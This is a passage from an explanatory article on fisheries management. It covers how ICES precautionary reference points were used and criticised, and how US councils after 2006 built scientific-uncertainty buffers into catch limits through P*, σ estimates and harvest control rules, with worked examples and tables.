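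With the stricter definition, at least 46% of cases would have been misses, since that is how often ICES advised no cut while fishing mortality was above Fpa. Some of this advice may still have been sensible, because if a stock is growing, the same catch each year is a shrinking share of it, and fishing mortality falls without a cut.

A hit also required only the right direction, so a cut could count as a hit even if it was too small. When a stock was outside both points and ICES advised a cut, managers reduced the quota by 18% on average. Suppose a stock has an Fpa of 0.4 and boats fish it at 0.8. If we ignore natural deaths, they take 55% of the fish in a year. If the stock starts the next year at the same size and the catch falls by 18%, they take 45%, which is an F of 0.6. Fishing mortality is still 50% above Fpa, even though everyone has obeyed the quota.

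Piet and Rice's explanation was that boats catch most of these species together. A boat that has used up its cod quota can go on fishing for haddock and throw the cod overboard, so a smaller cod quota may reduce landings without saving many cod. Wilson (2009), a sociologist who observed ICES meetings for *The Paradoxes of Transparency*, described how hard it was to give advice for such fisheries. In autumn 2003 the European Commission urgently wanted to know how different fleets affected North Sea cod. ICES scientists modelled the 83 fleets that had comparable data, which were complete for only one year. Small changes in how they defined a fleet noticeably changed the results. ICES's advisory committee then debated whether to recommend "a zero catch of cod" or the closure of every fishery that caught cod. The committee had good evidence that boats should not catch cod, but not enough to say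 how each fleet could avoid catching them.

Catch limits had a poor record more generally. Hoydal (2007) concluded in *Viewpoint*, an article on scientific advice and fisheries management, that they had rarely reduced fishing mortality as much as scientists predicted. He thought the focus on catch limits had distracted managers from other problems, notably fleets too large for the available fish. Catch limits can also make the next assessment worse. One scientist told Wilson that limits encourage boats to misreport their catches, and that scientists then have to guess how much boats misreport to set the next limit.

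Piet and Rice also expected stocks in poor condition to have a history of misses, but the stocks furthest below Bpa in 2002 had the most hits. They suggested that advice is better for stocks in poor condition, but that its quality hardly affects how the stocks do. The first suggestion is almost a matter of arithmetic, because a stock at a third of Bpa is still correctly placed below it when its size is overestimated twofold, whereas a 10% error can put a stock close to Bpa on the wrong side of it. A high hit rate may therefore mean that a stock has been in obvious trouble for years. The second suggestion is more tentative, since it rests on correlations across 16 stocks, but it is consistent with the problem of mixed catches.

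### Precautionary points used as targets

Every year ICES reminded managers that the precautionary points were "upper bounds on fishing mortality and lower bounds on biomass", not targets. Piet and Rice found the quoted phrase repeated in the advice for several stocks, but they suspected that managers commonly aimed for Bpa.

The form of the advice made this easy. When ICES introduced the reference points, Cefas, the British government's fisheries laboratory, explained that ICES would call a catch option inconsistent with the precautionary approach if it took a stock below Bpa or fishing mortality above Fpa. This gave managers a clear reason not to cross these lines but a much weaker reason to stay well away from them. Managers also seldom told ICES what they wanted from a fishery. According to *The language of fishery management advice offered by ICES* (2003), ICES had to base its advice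 on assumptions about their objectives.

Suppose Bpa is 100,000 tonnes, and scientists forecast that the stock will be 130,000 tonnes if boats catch nothing. If we ignore growth and natural deaths, a catch of up to 30,000 tonnes leaves the stock at or above Bpa. A minister under pressure from fishermen will be tempted to choose the full 30,000. If managers choose the largest such catch every year, the stock will hover around Bpa and spend about half its time below it. They will also use up the whole buffer every year, even when the forecast is too high.

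Piet and Rice's evidence that this was happening was statistical. If a stock varies around Bpa, it is below Bpa half the time. They argued that if assessment errors are unrelated to the state of the stock, half of those cases will look safe, which gives a miss rate of 25%. Whenever they used biomass, they had found a miss rate of 24% to 26%. They also expected 25% false alarms, and explained the lower rate they found by saying that some stocks were so far above Bpa that scientists rarely placed them below it.

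This argument is weaker than it looks, because it treats the estimate as no better than a coin toss, when real estimates carry some information. If the errors are as large as the stock's variation around Bpa, and both follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, only 12.5% of cases are misses. A bias that Piet and Rice mentioned elsewhere in their paper better explains the remainder. Assessments at the time overestimated biomass more often than they underestimated it, perhaps because fishermen did not report all the fish they killed. Overestimates produce more misses and fewer false alarms. Misses were especially common in the mid-1990s, when many assessments are now known to have had this bias.

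The fishing mortality figures do not fit the idea of a target either. If managers had aimed for Fpa and hit it on average, fishing mortality would have exceeded it in about half of cases, but it did so in 91%. Many of these cases date from before 1998, but even in the last years of the record fewer than 20% of stocks were below Fpa. Managers either were not aiming for Fpa or could not reach it. Exceptions included the countries that fished Norwegian spring-spawning herring, which agreed on a rate stricter than ICES's Fpa.

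The confusion showed in the language people used. *An evaluation of the management procedure used for ICES roundfish stocks*, a study of cod and similar species, described the points as triggers for action to keep stocks from crossing their limits. But Wilson, who had spent years studying ICES, defined Bpa in his list of abbreviations as a "precautionary target". The habit of calling these points targets has continued with the newer reference points. Stockholm University's *Decision makers need to read the 'fine print' in ICES advice* (2024), a memo that urges politicians to be more cautious, calls the ICES trigger biomass a "target level".

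A buffer used as a target leaves little room for mistakes, so Piet and Rice thought managers should keep stocks well above Bpa. This would reduce both misses and false alarms, because the distance between the stock and Bpa would be larger than the usual error. Raising Bpa alone would reduce misses but probably cause more unnecessary cuts. They also pointed out that ICES corrects some of its mistakes by assessing stocks every year. If it misses a stock that is below Bpa and boats continue to deplete it, the stock falls further below Bpa and ICES is more likely to notice at the next assessment. Under a plan that fixes catches for several years, the same mistake can do much more damage before anyone corrects it.

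### "The risk of a risk"

In *Limits to transparency* (2007), Hauge, Nielsen and Korsbrekke criticised the concept itself, objecting that ICES had only loosely defined the harm it wanted to avoid. ICES describes a stock below Blim as having reduced reproductive capacity. This can mean half the maximum recruitment, as on Rosenberg and Restrepo's curve, or an unknown effect, as for the many stocks whose Blim was the lowest biomass on record. A manager who reads that two stocks have fallen below Blim cannot tell whether they face the same danger.

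Hauge and colleagues wrote that Bpa stood for "the risk of a risk", because a stock estimated at Bpa may be below Blim, and a stock below Blim may produce fewer young (poor recruitment). If the chance of being below Blim is 5%, and a stock below Blim has a 50% chance of poor recruitment as a result, the chance of this harm is 2.5%. If poor recruitment is nearly certain below Blim, the chance is close to 5%. ICES had asked managers to decide how much risk to accept, but it did not tell them how likely the harm was or how bad it would be. The advice still had this ambiguity in 2009, when ICES classified a stock as being "at risk of reduced reproductive capacity".

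Hauge and colleagues also objected that the framework mixed past and present uncertainty. Scientists choose σ once, usually from experience with earlier assessments, and Bpa then stays the same for years, even if a survey fails and this year's estimate is twice as uncertain as usual. The US rule for marine mammals handles this better, because its margin grows with the error of the current estimate. In her 2003 paper, Hauge had already called the ICES points static and argued that they covered only part of the uncertainty.

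Piet and Rice described a related problem caused by changes to the assessment model. A new model can revise the estimates for a stock's whole history, so a Bpa from a 1999 assessment may not suit estimates made in 2002. Suppose Bpa is 100,000 tonnes and scientists estimate the stock at 90,000. If they adopt a model that raises every estimate by 20%, the estimate rises to 108,000 tonnes and the stock appears to have recovered, although the sea contains no more fish. To avoid this, scientists have to recalculate Bpa with the new model.

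σ did not include some of the most important uncertainty. At a meeting of ICES's advisory committee in October 2004, Wilson's observer recorded a discussion of a stock close to Blim. One scientist said that whether the stock was above or below Blim depended largely on how they built the model, and that they could not really tell. For another group of stocks, different models gave contradictory results, and the scientists decided to present four assessments. Hauge suggested that ICES replace some of its numbers with descriptions of what scientists did not know. That would be a more honest way to report such disagreements, but managers cannot work out from a description how much to reduce a catch.

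Most of the critics objected to reducing caution to a few numbers, not to caution itself. In Wilson's survey of more than 400 scientists, the average agreement that managers should choose lower fishing pressure when a stock's condition is uncertain was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. A scientist at the European Commission told Wilson's team that the work on reference points had blocked research on mixed fisheries for years and produced hardly any results. A biologist employed by the fishing industry complained instead that ICES scientists questioned good news about stocks more than was reasonable.

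Wilson himself objected that scientists often treated the choice of how cautious to be as an objective result, although it is political because it decides whether present or future fishermen bear the risk of an error. Nolde Nielsen (2008), in *Boundary construction in mandated science*, likewise argued that the uncertainty in ICES's advice made a clean separation of science and politics impossible. The 5% in the buffers looks like a scientific finding, but ICES had left the choice of percentage to managers. Managers who had not said what they wanted were unlikely to propose a different one.

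### Stocks without a buffer

All these checks covered stocks that scientists knew fairly well. Piet and Rice had to leave out stocks without a regular assessment or precautionary points, and warned that this could make the overall picture misleading. North Sea mackerel, for instance, had dropped out of the assessments when it fell to a very low biomass. Fishing had reduced spurdog (a small shark) and thornback ray to a fraction of their former numbers, but ICES did not regularly assess either. If scientists count only assessed stocks, the share in good condition can rise because a badly depleted stock is no longer assessed.

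Cadrin and Pastoors (2008), in *Precautionary harvest policies and the uncertainty paradox*, found the same gap across the whole ICES area and in US waters. After nearly a decade of precautionary control rules, the status of a large share of the stocks in both systems was still uncertain. Scientists lacked some of the necessary estimates or reference points for these stocks, so the rules worked only where data were good. The paradox in the title is that managers should be most careful with the stocks they know least about, but those stocks had no formal buffer.

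This is hard to avoid because Bpa cannot be calculated for a stock that nobody has assessed. The 1995 UN agreement allowed provisional values to be borrowed from similar stocks, but doing so was still far from general practice.

Cadrin and Pastoors reported that managers had generally brought fishing mortality within the prescribed limits for stocks with full assessments and reference points. The number of ICES stocks with fishing mortality above the limit had fallen since 1997, but the number that needed rebuilding had risen, partly because of too much fishing and partly because ICES had revised its reference points. In the US both numbers had fallen, as had the number of stocks with an unknown status, though some of the improvement came from revised reference points and redrawn stock boundaries. ICES has since extended its system to more of the poorly known stocks, and its *Technical guidelines*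 now include control rules and reference points for stocks that lack a full assessment.

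## 2006 to 2011: the US requirement to reduce catches for scientific uncertainty

ICES can only advise, and ministers are free to allow a larger catch. In the US, Congress made catch limits compulsory in 2006, and the government then issued guidelines telling managers to allow for scientific error when setting the limits. To do this with a formula, managers had to say how much risk they would accept, and scientists had to find out how wrong their estimates usually were. Neither step had been common in the ICES system.

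### Catch limits become compulsory

The Magnuson-Stevens Act is the main US law on fishing in federal waters. Under it, eight regional councils write management plans and the federal government approves them. Before 2006, councils could try to prevent overfishing with size limits, limits on how much a boat could land per trip, or fewer days at sea. The 2006 amendment required plans to include annual catch limits low enough to prevent overfishing, and measures to hold fishermen to them. The deadline was 2010 for stocks already subject to overfishing and 2011 for all others, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Annual Catch Limits*. Congress exempted most species that live for only about a year, as well as some stocks under international agreements.

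The amendment left important terms undefined. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the agency that oversees the councils, defined them in its *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines* (2009). At the time, 41 stocks were subject to overfishing. The draft guidelines drew more than 158,000 comments, many of them form letters. Environmental groups generally supported the draft but wanted stricter rules, while the fishing industry and some councils found it confusing or too strict. The guidelines do not have the force of law, but a council that ignores them risks having its plan rejected.

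The guidelines put three catch levels in order:

OFL ≥ ABC ≥ ACL

The overfishing limit (OFL) is the catch that fishing at FMSY would produce this year, so it rises and falls with the stock. For the invented cod stock from earlier, estimated at 80,000 tonnes, the OFL is about 20,700 tonnes. The acceptable biological catch (ABC) is the OFL reduced for scientific uncertainty. The annual catch limit (ACL) is the legal limit and may not exceed the ABC.

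This last rule depended on how NMFS read the law. Congress had forbidden councils to set catch limits above the "fishing level recommendations" of their scientists, but had not defined the phrase. Some commenters thought it meant the OFL, which would have let councils set catches with no buffer. NMFS decided that it meant the ABC.

Environmental groups and others wanted NMFS to replace "≥" with ">" to make a buffer compulsory. NMFS refused because a buffer might occasionally be unnecessary. But if a council sets all three levels equal without a good justification, the government may presume that the council's plan will not prevent overfishing.

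### A separate allowance for management error

The ABC covers errors in the science, such as a wrong estimate of the stock's size or of FMSY. NMFS noted that many assessments had repeatedly overestimated how large the stock would be in the near future. It told scientists to allow for this pattern too when they recommend an ABC.

NMFS wanted councils to deal separately with differences between planned and actual catches, which it called management uncertainty. This uncertainty is often large in recreational fisheries, where managers rely on surveys and may learn the total catch only after the season. NMFS suggested that councils measure it by comparing past catches with past targets. If anglers tend to exceed the target by 10%, a council with a limit of 18,900 tonnes could set a target of 17,200. The draft guidelines had made such a target compulsory, but the final version made it optional.

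Councils must also decide in advance what happens if the catch exceeds the limit. NMFS gave the example of a fishery in which each angler may keep three fish. If the catch exceeds the limit by 5–25%, the allowance falls to two fish the next year, and if by more than 25%, it falls to one. If the catch exceeds the limit more than once in four years, the council should review its whole system. Comparing the catch with the limit requires only catch records, so councils can do it even for stocks whose size nobody has estimated. However, it shows only whether the catch stayed within the limit. A catch can stay below the limit every year and still be too high if the scientists overestimated the stock.

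Some commenters objected that an allowance for scientific error, another for management error and a further reduction for economic or ecological reasons would together make the catch unnecessarily small. NMFS replied that councils should reduce catches only as much as the law required.

### Who chooses the risk

Some commenters argued that allowing for scientific uncertainty was a policy decision, so scientists should recommend only the OFL and leave the rest to the councils. NMFS gave scientists the technical question of how uncertain the OFL is, and gave the councils the policy question of how much risk of overfishing to accept. Each council's scientific and statistical committee, a panel of outside and government experts, uses both answers to recommend an ABC. The committee may depart from the result of the formula if it explains why.

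ICES had made a similar division in 1998, but it could calculate a Bpa even if managers had not chosen an acceptable level of risk. Under the US procedure, the committee needs the council to choose that level before it can recommend an ABC. Members of all eight committees discussed the new task at a workshop in the US Virgin Islands in November 2009. According to *Report of a National SSC Workshop on Establishing a Scientific Basis* (Witherell 2010), they generally agreed that the choice of risk belonged to the councils. They thought scientists could help by showing how different risk levels would affect future catches, stock sizes, costs and benefits. Several councils were already developing a probability method, while others planned fixed percentage reductions for at least some stocks.

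The accepted probability that the ABC is above the true OFL is called P* ("P-star"). Commenters proposed limits on the risk that councils could accept, such as requiring an 80% or 90% chance of success. NMFS did not prescribe a value for P*, because the costs and benefits of caution differ between fisheries and many stocks lack the data to calculate a probability. Under its 2009 guidelines, the probability of overfishing could not exceed 50% and should be lower.

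NMFS revised the guidelines in October 2016, after councils raised concerns about putting catch limits into practice, according to the Federal Register. The current text, *National Standards* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), still sets 50% as the limit for a council that uses a probability, but it also allows other methods. The rule for choosing the risk no longer includes the advice that the probability should be below 50%, although NMFS still expects the ABC to be below the OFL in most cases. A council can also phase in a large change in the ABC over up to three years, provided the catch never exceeds the OFL. If a new assessment shows that a stock is much smaller than scientists had thought, the council can therefore temporarily use part of the buffer to avoid a sudden cut.

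### From a fishing rate to a catch

Many councils adopted a method that came from research begun before the amendment. In 2003 Michael Prager and colleagues published *Targets and limits for management of fisheries*, which explained how to set a target for fishing mortality far enough below the limit to keep the risk of crossing it at a chosen level. Their method allowed for error in the limit itself, because scientists do not know FMSY exactly and ignoring this error makes overfishing more likely.

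The new law required limits on catch, though, and the same catch can be harmless for a large stock and excessive for a small one. Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008), in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, adapted the method to the law. They argued that it is impossible to fish without some risk of overfishing, so managers should state the risk they accept. Their procedure works as follows:

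1. Create thousands of versions of the stock that differ in size and in the ages of the fish, to represent what scientists do not know about it.
2. Choose a trial catch and take it from each version, with some random variation because boats never catch exactly the planned amount.
3. Calculate the fishing mortality this causes in each version, and compare the results with the range of plausible values for FMSY.
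4. Adjust the trial catch until the probability of overfishing equals P*.
5. Move every version forward by a year, adding young fish and subtracting deaths, and repeat the process for the next year's catch.

They tried the procedure on gag, a grouper found off the southeastern US, using 10,000 versions of the stock. A 2006 assessment had found that boats were overfishing gag and that its biomass was almost 90% of the level that produces the maximum sustainable yield. With a P* of 0.1, fishing mortality fell when the new catches began in 2008. The stock then grew, and so did the permitted catch. A lower P* meant a smaller catch at first but let the stock grow faster, so the difference in catch between more and less cautious policies shrank over the years. More precise control over what boats caught allowed a larger catch at the same risk.

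Shertzer and colleagues also warned that a small yearly risk adds up. If each year has an independent probability P* of overfishing, the chance of overfishing at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − P*)^T. Over five years, this is 41% with a P* of 0.1 and 92% with a P* of 0.4. In practice, errors persist from year to year. If councils set several years' catches from a single assessment, overfishing is likely in all of those years when the assessment is too optimistic and unlikely in any when it is too pessimistic.

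The gag assessment gave a single estimate of the number of fish at each age, with no measure of its uncertainty. Shertzer and colleagues had to assume one, using the year-to-year variation in recruitment. The procedure could then calculate a catch for any P*, but the reliability of that catch depended on their assumption.

### Deriving the buffer from P*

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off California, Oregon and Washington, adopted a simpler version that requires no simulation. It assumes that the true OFL has a lognormal distribution around the estimate:

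ln(true OFL) = ln(OFL) + ε

Here OFL is the scientists' estimate, and ε is an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The council wants an ABC that has a probability P* of being above the true OFL. This happens when

ε < ln(ABC) − ln(OFL)

Let z be the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share P* of the probability below it. An error with standard deviation σ has a probability P* of being below σz, so the right-hand side must equal σz:

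ln(ABC/OFL) = σz

ABC = OFL × e^(σz)

If P* is 0.5, z is zero and the ABC equals the OFL. For any lower P*, z is negative and the ABC is smaller than the OFL. With a P* of 0.40, z is −0.253, so with a σ of 0.36 the ABC is 91% of the OFL (e^(−0.253 × 0.36) ≈ 0.91). For the invented cod, the OFL is 20,700 tonnes and the ABC is about 18,900 tonnes.

The formula resembles the one ICES uses for Bpa, but ICES supposes that a stock is exactly at its limit and calculates how likely scientists are to mistake it for a safe one. The US formula starts with the estimate and gives the probability that the true value is lower, which is closer to what managers want to know. However, this works only if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

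### Measuring σ on the west coast

The Pacific council's scientific committee now needed a value for σ. The council's groundfish plan covered about 90 species, but scientists had assessed fewer than 30% of them, several only once, so the committee could not measure the error separately for each stock. It decided to measure the error for the best-studied stocks and apply the result to the others. This work produced the σ of 0.36, which committee members and colleagues published in the study by Ralston et al.

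They collected 81 assessments of 17 stocks: 15 groundfish stocks, Pacific sardine and Pacific mackerel. Each stock had between two assessments (chilipepper, a rockfish) and 15 (whiting). They left out assessments in which scientists had only added new data to an existing model, because the council's rules limited how much such updates could change. They then compared the biomass that different assessments gave for the same year, using at most the last 20 years of each stock's history.

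Suppose three assessments put a stock's biomass in 2000 at 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes. On a logarithmic scale, the middle estimate is 0.22 from each of the others. Ralston and colleagues considered three ways to turn such differences into a σ:

| How to measure the spread | Average σ over the 17 stocks |
|---|---|
| Compare every assessment with every other one | 0.382 |
| Compare each assessment with the mean of all of them | 0.337 |
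| Compare earlier assessments with the latest one | 0.307 |

Comparing every pair of assessments means taking the ratio of two uncertain numbers. This exaggerates the error of each, so Ralston and colleagues divided the result by √2. Comparing earlier assessments with the latest one assumes that the latest is right. In the example, the earlier estimates would be wrong by 0.22 each if the latest assessment gave 100,000 tonnes, but by 0.22 and 0.45 if it gave 125,000. A single new assessment could therefore change σ considerably.

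The committee chose the deviations from the mean because it regarded the mean as the best available estimate of the true biomass, and because a new assessment would usually change the mean only a little. The result also lay between the other two results. The average σ hardly depended on the period, staying between 0.34 and 0.37 with 15, 10 or 5 years of data instead of 20.

The σ for individual stocks varied much more, from 0.10 for darkblotched rockfish to 0.92 for shortspine thornyhead. Each of these comes from only three assessments, so much of the difference may be due to chance. The pooled σ was 0.42 for rockfish, 0.28 for roundfish such as whiting, 0.30 for flatfish and 0.34 for sardine and mackerel. A statistical test gave no support for treating the groups separately, so Ralston and colleagues combined all the deviations into a single σ of 0.358, which they rounded to 0.36.

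One unusual stock, shortspine thornyhead, supplied 39 of the 991 deviations but about a quarter of the total squared deviation. Without it, the pooled σ would be about 0.32. The 95% confidence interval of 0.342 to 0.374 is too narrow because its calculation assumes that the deviations are independent, but they come from only 81 assessments, which reuse much of the same data.

Overall, the disagreement between assessments was 37%, about twice their stated error of 18%. It exceeded the stated error for 13 of the 17 stocks. The largest exception was Pacific sardine, with a stated error of 41% and a disagreement of 21%.

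### Why 0.36 is a lower bound

Ralston and colleagues measured only the error in the biomass estimate. They left out the errors in the forecast and in FMSY, as well as the effects of climate and of other species, which are hard to quantify.

If the missing errors are independent of the measured one, their variances add. If FMSY has a σ of 0.3, for example, the combined σ is √(0.36² + 0.3²), or 0.47. Raising σ from 0.36 to 0.47 lowers the ABC only from 91% to 89% of the OFL at a P* of 0.40, but from 55% to 46% at a P* of 0.05.

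Ralston and colleagues also examined the pessimistic and optimistic alternatives that west coast assessments include alongside the main model. Scientists are supposed to give each alternative a probability of 25%. In three of the nine cases examined, the alternatives implied an error above 37%. Ralston and colleagues recommended a fuller analysis because many assessments had not stated the probabilities clearly.

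They did not expect 0.36 to apply everywhere. Scientists on the west coast mostly use the same modelling software, and assessments elsewhere may differ from each other by a larger or smaller amount.

### Doubling σ for stocks with less data

All 81 assessments were of stocks with good data. The committee recommended doubling σ to 0.72 for stocks with moderate data and doubling it again to 1.44 for stocks with poor data. The council adopted these values and kept 0.72 and 1.44 until it revised its σ values in 2019. The stated reason was a consensus that uncertainty cannot be lower for stocks with less data. This justifies a σ of at least 0.36, but it does not explain why the committee chose 0.72 rather than 0.5 or 1. Nobody had measured the error for these stocks. With a σ of 1.44, there is about a one in three chance that the true OFL is less than a quarter of the estimate or more than four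 times the estimate.

The table shows the ABC as a percentage of the OFL for each σ and several values of P*.

| P* | σ = 0.36 (good data) | σ = 0.72 (moderate data) | σ = 1.44 (poor data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.40 | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

At a P* of 0.40, a stock that moves from poor to good data gets an ABC almost a third larger for the same OFL, so fishermen gain from better surveys, as they do under the US rule for marine mammals. The table also shows that science and policy are less separate than NMFS described. By doubling σ twice, the scientists reduced the ABC for a poorly known stock from 91% to 69% of the OFL. Lowering P* from 0.40 to 0.30, which was the council's choice to make, would have reduced the ABC for a well-known stock by less.

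The formula requires an estimate of the OFL, but for some stocks scientists have only a record of past catches. For these, NMFS pointed to simpler rules, such as setting the ABC at 75% of the recent average catch, which provides a buffer without stating a probability of overfishing.

In June 2010 the Pacific council chose a P* of 0.45 for stocks with good data and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the others. For the 21 stocks with good data, this meant a 4% cut in the catch to allow for scientific uncertainty. For ten of them, this cut was the whole difference between the OFL and the ACL for 2011. For the other 11, the ACL was 12% to 83% of the OFL, because the council also made reductions to rebuild depleted stocks or for economic and ecological reasons. Shortspine thornyhead got the same 4% buffer, although using its own σ of 0.92 would have made the buffer 11%.

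### What a P* near 0.5 protects against

With a P* of 0.40, an error in σ has little effect on the probability of overfishing. If scientists use a σ of 0.36 when the right value is 0.72, the probability is 45% instead of 40%. With a P* of 0.05, the same error raises it from 5% to 21%. A council that accepts a high risk therefore has less reason to worry that 0.36 is too low, but only because its buffer is already small.

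Bias is a much bigger problem. If assessments typically overestimate the stock by 20%, with a σ of 0.36 around that bias, a catch intended to have a 40% chance of causing overfishing has a 60% chance. The σ from Ralston and colleagues does not include such a bias, but ICES's proposal to compare old estimates with later ones would have measured the part that later assessments correct.

P* also does not account for how far the catch might exceed the true OFL. With a σ of 0.36, there is a 5% chance that the true OFL is at most 55% of the estimate. In that case, a council that set the ABC at 91% of the estimate would allow a catch at least 65% above the true OFL. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach*, a study of the P* method, likewise concluded that the choice of P* alone does not provide enough information about all the risks of a control rule.

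### Why P* and the ICES 5% are not comparable

A P* of 0.40 seems much riskier than the 5% that ICES accepts. The formulas also look comparable, because both use the factor e^(1.645σ) when the probability is 5%. With a σ of 0.36, ICES would set Bpa at 1.81 times Blim, and a council with a P* of 0.05 would divide the OFL by 1.81. The council's calculation would cut the catch for the invented cod stock by 45%, from 20,700 to 11,500 tonnes.

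But P* and the ICES 5% refer to different events. P* is the probability that a catch equal to the ABC causes overfishing, which means fishing the stock at a rate above FMSY for a year. The ICES 5% refers to the probability that the stock is below Blim. The eCFR similarly distinguishes "overfishing", which refers to how fast boats remove fish, from "overfished", which refers to a stock that is too small. A large stock can withstand a year of fishing slightly above FMSY with little harm, but a badly depleted stock can be below Blim even when nobody is fishing it and the probability of overfishing is zero.

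Suppose the cod has a Blim of 70,000 tonnes and σ is 0.36. The chance that the stock is below Blim is about 0.2% if scientists estimate it at 200,000 tonnes, and 36% if they estimate it at 80,000 tonnes. A council with a P* of 0.40 accepts a 40% risk of overfishing in both cases.

The ICES rule has no buffer against overfishing in this sense. When a stock is at or above MSY Btrigger, the rule sets fishing mortality at FMSY, which amounts to a P* of 0.5. The next table compares the catches for the two stock sizes, with MSY Btrigger at 100,000 tonnes as before.

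| Estimated stock | Catch under the ICES rule | ABC with a P* of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tonnes | 51,800 tonnes | 47,300 tonnes |
| 80,000 tonnes | 17,000 tonnes | 18,900 tonnes |

The P* formula is more cautious than the ICES rule when the stock is large and less cautious when it is small. US councils can combine P* with a rule that lowers fishing mortality as a stock shrinks, and the guidelines advise them to consider one. The law requires a plan to rebuild any stock that falls below a minimum size. Councils should set that minimum at between half and all of the average biomass expected from fishing at FMSY.

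## 2011 to 2020: how US councils chose their risk levels and revised their uncertainty estimates

The 2006 amendment gave eight councils the same task, and they produced very different rules. *Harvest control rules used in US federal fisheries management* (Free, Smith and colleagues, 2023) sorts the control rules for all 507 federally managed stocks and groups of stocks into seven types. Some rules derive the catch from past catches, hold it constant, or leave a fixed number of fish to breed. The others set a fishing mortality that either stays constant or falls as the stock shrinks, in steps, along a slope, or both. In *US Reference Points and Buffers*, a talk to ICES's advisory committee, Gaichas (2026) noted that the councils' methods differ but all put a buffer on fishing mortality. ICES puts its main buffer on biomass.

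### Different rules under the same law

The Mid-Atlantic council, which manages summer flounder, scup and other stocks from New York to North Carolina, set P* according to stock size. Under its 2011 policy, P* was 0.40 for most stocks at or above BMSY (the average biomass expected from fishing at FMSY) and 0.35 for species whose biology made them unusually vulnerable. Below BMSY, P* fell in a straight line as biomass declined, reaching zero at a tenth of BMSY, where the ABC is also zero.

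The council relaxed this policy in 2020. The maximum P* no longer depends on the species, and the line has two parts:

P* = 0.45 × (B/BMSY − 0.1)/0.9, if B is between 0.1 and 1 times BMSY

P* = 0.45 + 0.08 × (B/BMSY − 1), if B is between 1 and 1.5 times BMSY

When stock biomass is above 1.5 times BMSY, P* stays at 0.49. This policy still applied in early 2026, when Gaichas presented it to ICES as the council's approach.

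The council's scientific committee sets σ by grading each assessment on nine criteria, including data quality, retrospective error and whether simpler evidence such as survey trends agrees with the model. It then gives the OFL a coefficient of variation of 60%, 100% or 150%, which corresponds to a σ of 0.55, 0.83 or 1.09. Even the smallest σ is well above the 0.36 that Ralston and colleagues measured on the west coast and called a lower bound. However, the grades rest on the committee's judgement, and nobody has measured whether assessments given a coefficient of 100% are wrong by that much.

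The New England council uses a simpler rule, without σ or P*, for cod, haddock and other groundfish. It sets the ABC at the catch from fishing at 75% of FMSY, or at a lower rate if a depleted stock needs one to rebuild.

For some stocks without an assessment, the Gulf council, which manages fishing from Texas to western Florida, uses average past landings as the OFL. It sets the ABC at 100%, 85%, 75% or 65% of that average, with 75% as the default. If the σ for such stocks were 1.44, the value the Pacific council used at the time for poor data, these percentages would correspond to a P* of 0.50, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38. But average landings don't measure how much catch a stock can support. If boats had been taking twice that amount, even 65% of the average would be too high.

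The choice of rule makes a large difference to the allowed catch from the invented cod stock. Suppose its BMSY is 160,000 tonnes and the committee grades the assessment at 100%, so that σ is 0.83. If the stock is estimated at 80,000 tonnes, half of BMSY, the 2020 Mid-Atlantic policy sets P* at 0.20. The corresponding z is −0.84, and the ABC is 20,700 × e^(−0.84 × 0.83), or about 10,300 tonnes. Under the New England rule, F is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, and boats may take 16,100 tonnes.

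| | Stock estimated at 200,000 tonnes | Stock estimated at 80,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | 51,800 | 20,700 |
| ABC, Mid-Atlantic policy of 2011 | 42,000 | 9,600 |
| ABC, Mid-Atlantic policy of 2020 | 48,700 | 10,300 |
| ABC, New England rule | 40,300 | 16,100 |

The New England rule is stricter for the large stock and much more lenient for the small one. For both, it implies a 38% probability of overfishing if σ is 0.83 and 24% if σ is 0.36. A fixed percentage thus keeps the cut constant and lets the risk vary with the quality of the assessment, while P* fixes the risk and varies the cut. With a fixed percentage, nobody can argue for a larger catch by arguing for a smaller σ, but fishermen also gain less from better surveys.

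### Concerns that the model leaves out

The North Pacific council, which manages fishing off Alaska, sorted its groundfish into six tiers by the quality of information long before the 2006 amendment. For many of its assessed stocks, it sets the OFL with F35%, the fishing mortality at which an average young fish produces 35% as many eggs over its life as it would without fishing. The highest permissible ABC uses F40%, the lower rate that keeps egg production at 40%. Both rates fall once the stock is below a set size. For stocks with only estimates of biomass and the natural death rate, or only a catch history, the ABC is at most 75% of the OFL.

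Under this system the distance between F35% and F40% is the same whether the assessment is good or bad. Since 2018 scientists have therefore added a risk table to each full assessment, in which they grade their concern about the assessment itself, the population's dynamics, the ecosystem and, in later versions, the fishery's performance. High concern in any of these areas can justify an ABC below the maximum.

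In an early case, the forecast in the 2018 Alaska sablefish assessment rose steeply because the model had estimated an extraordinarily large 2014 year class. The scientists did not trust that estimate enough to base catches on it, so they recommended a 2019 ABC about 45% below the maximum under the tier rule. With a σ of 0.36, a council would need a P* of about 0.05 to get a cut that size.

Risk tables can thus cover errors that no σ includes, such as those from a failed survey or a heatwave that the model leaves out. But they have no formula for turning a grade into a percentage cut, so two groups of scientists with the same concerns may recommend different cuts. Scientists also have to avoid reducing the catch twice for the same problem, once in the model and again in the table.

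### How councils settled on a level of risk

The choice of P* was a policy decision, which the west coast's Pacific council made through discussion. A National Marine Fisheries Service report (2019) on changes to that council's buffers quotes a council document that gives two readings of P*. It can be the actual probability of overfishing, or a broader expression of how much risk the council will tolerate. According to the document, both readings have merit, but the second is more useful and closer to how the council really decides. On that reading, a P* of 0.45 is a setting the council chose after seeing what catch it would produce, not a prediction of overfishing in 45% of years.

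Other councils commissioned simulations. The Mid-Atlantic council hired the University of Maryland to test the rules it was considering. Vaughan, Punt and colleagues reviewed the work in January 2012, a few months after the council's first policy took effect (*Peer Review of Wilberg et al*, 2012). When the council revised the policy, it received evidence earlier in the process. Before its meeting of 9 December 2019, Muffley sent members a staff recommendation, a simulation study and a draft economic study (*Risk Policy Framework Meeting #2*, 2019).

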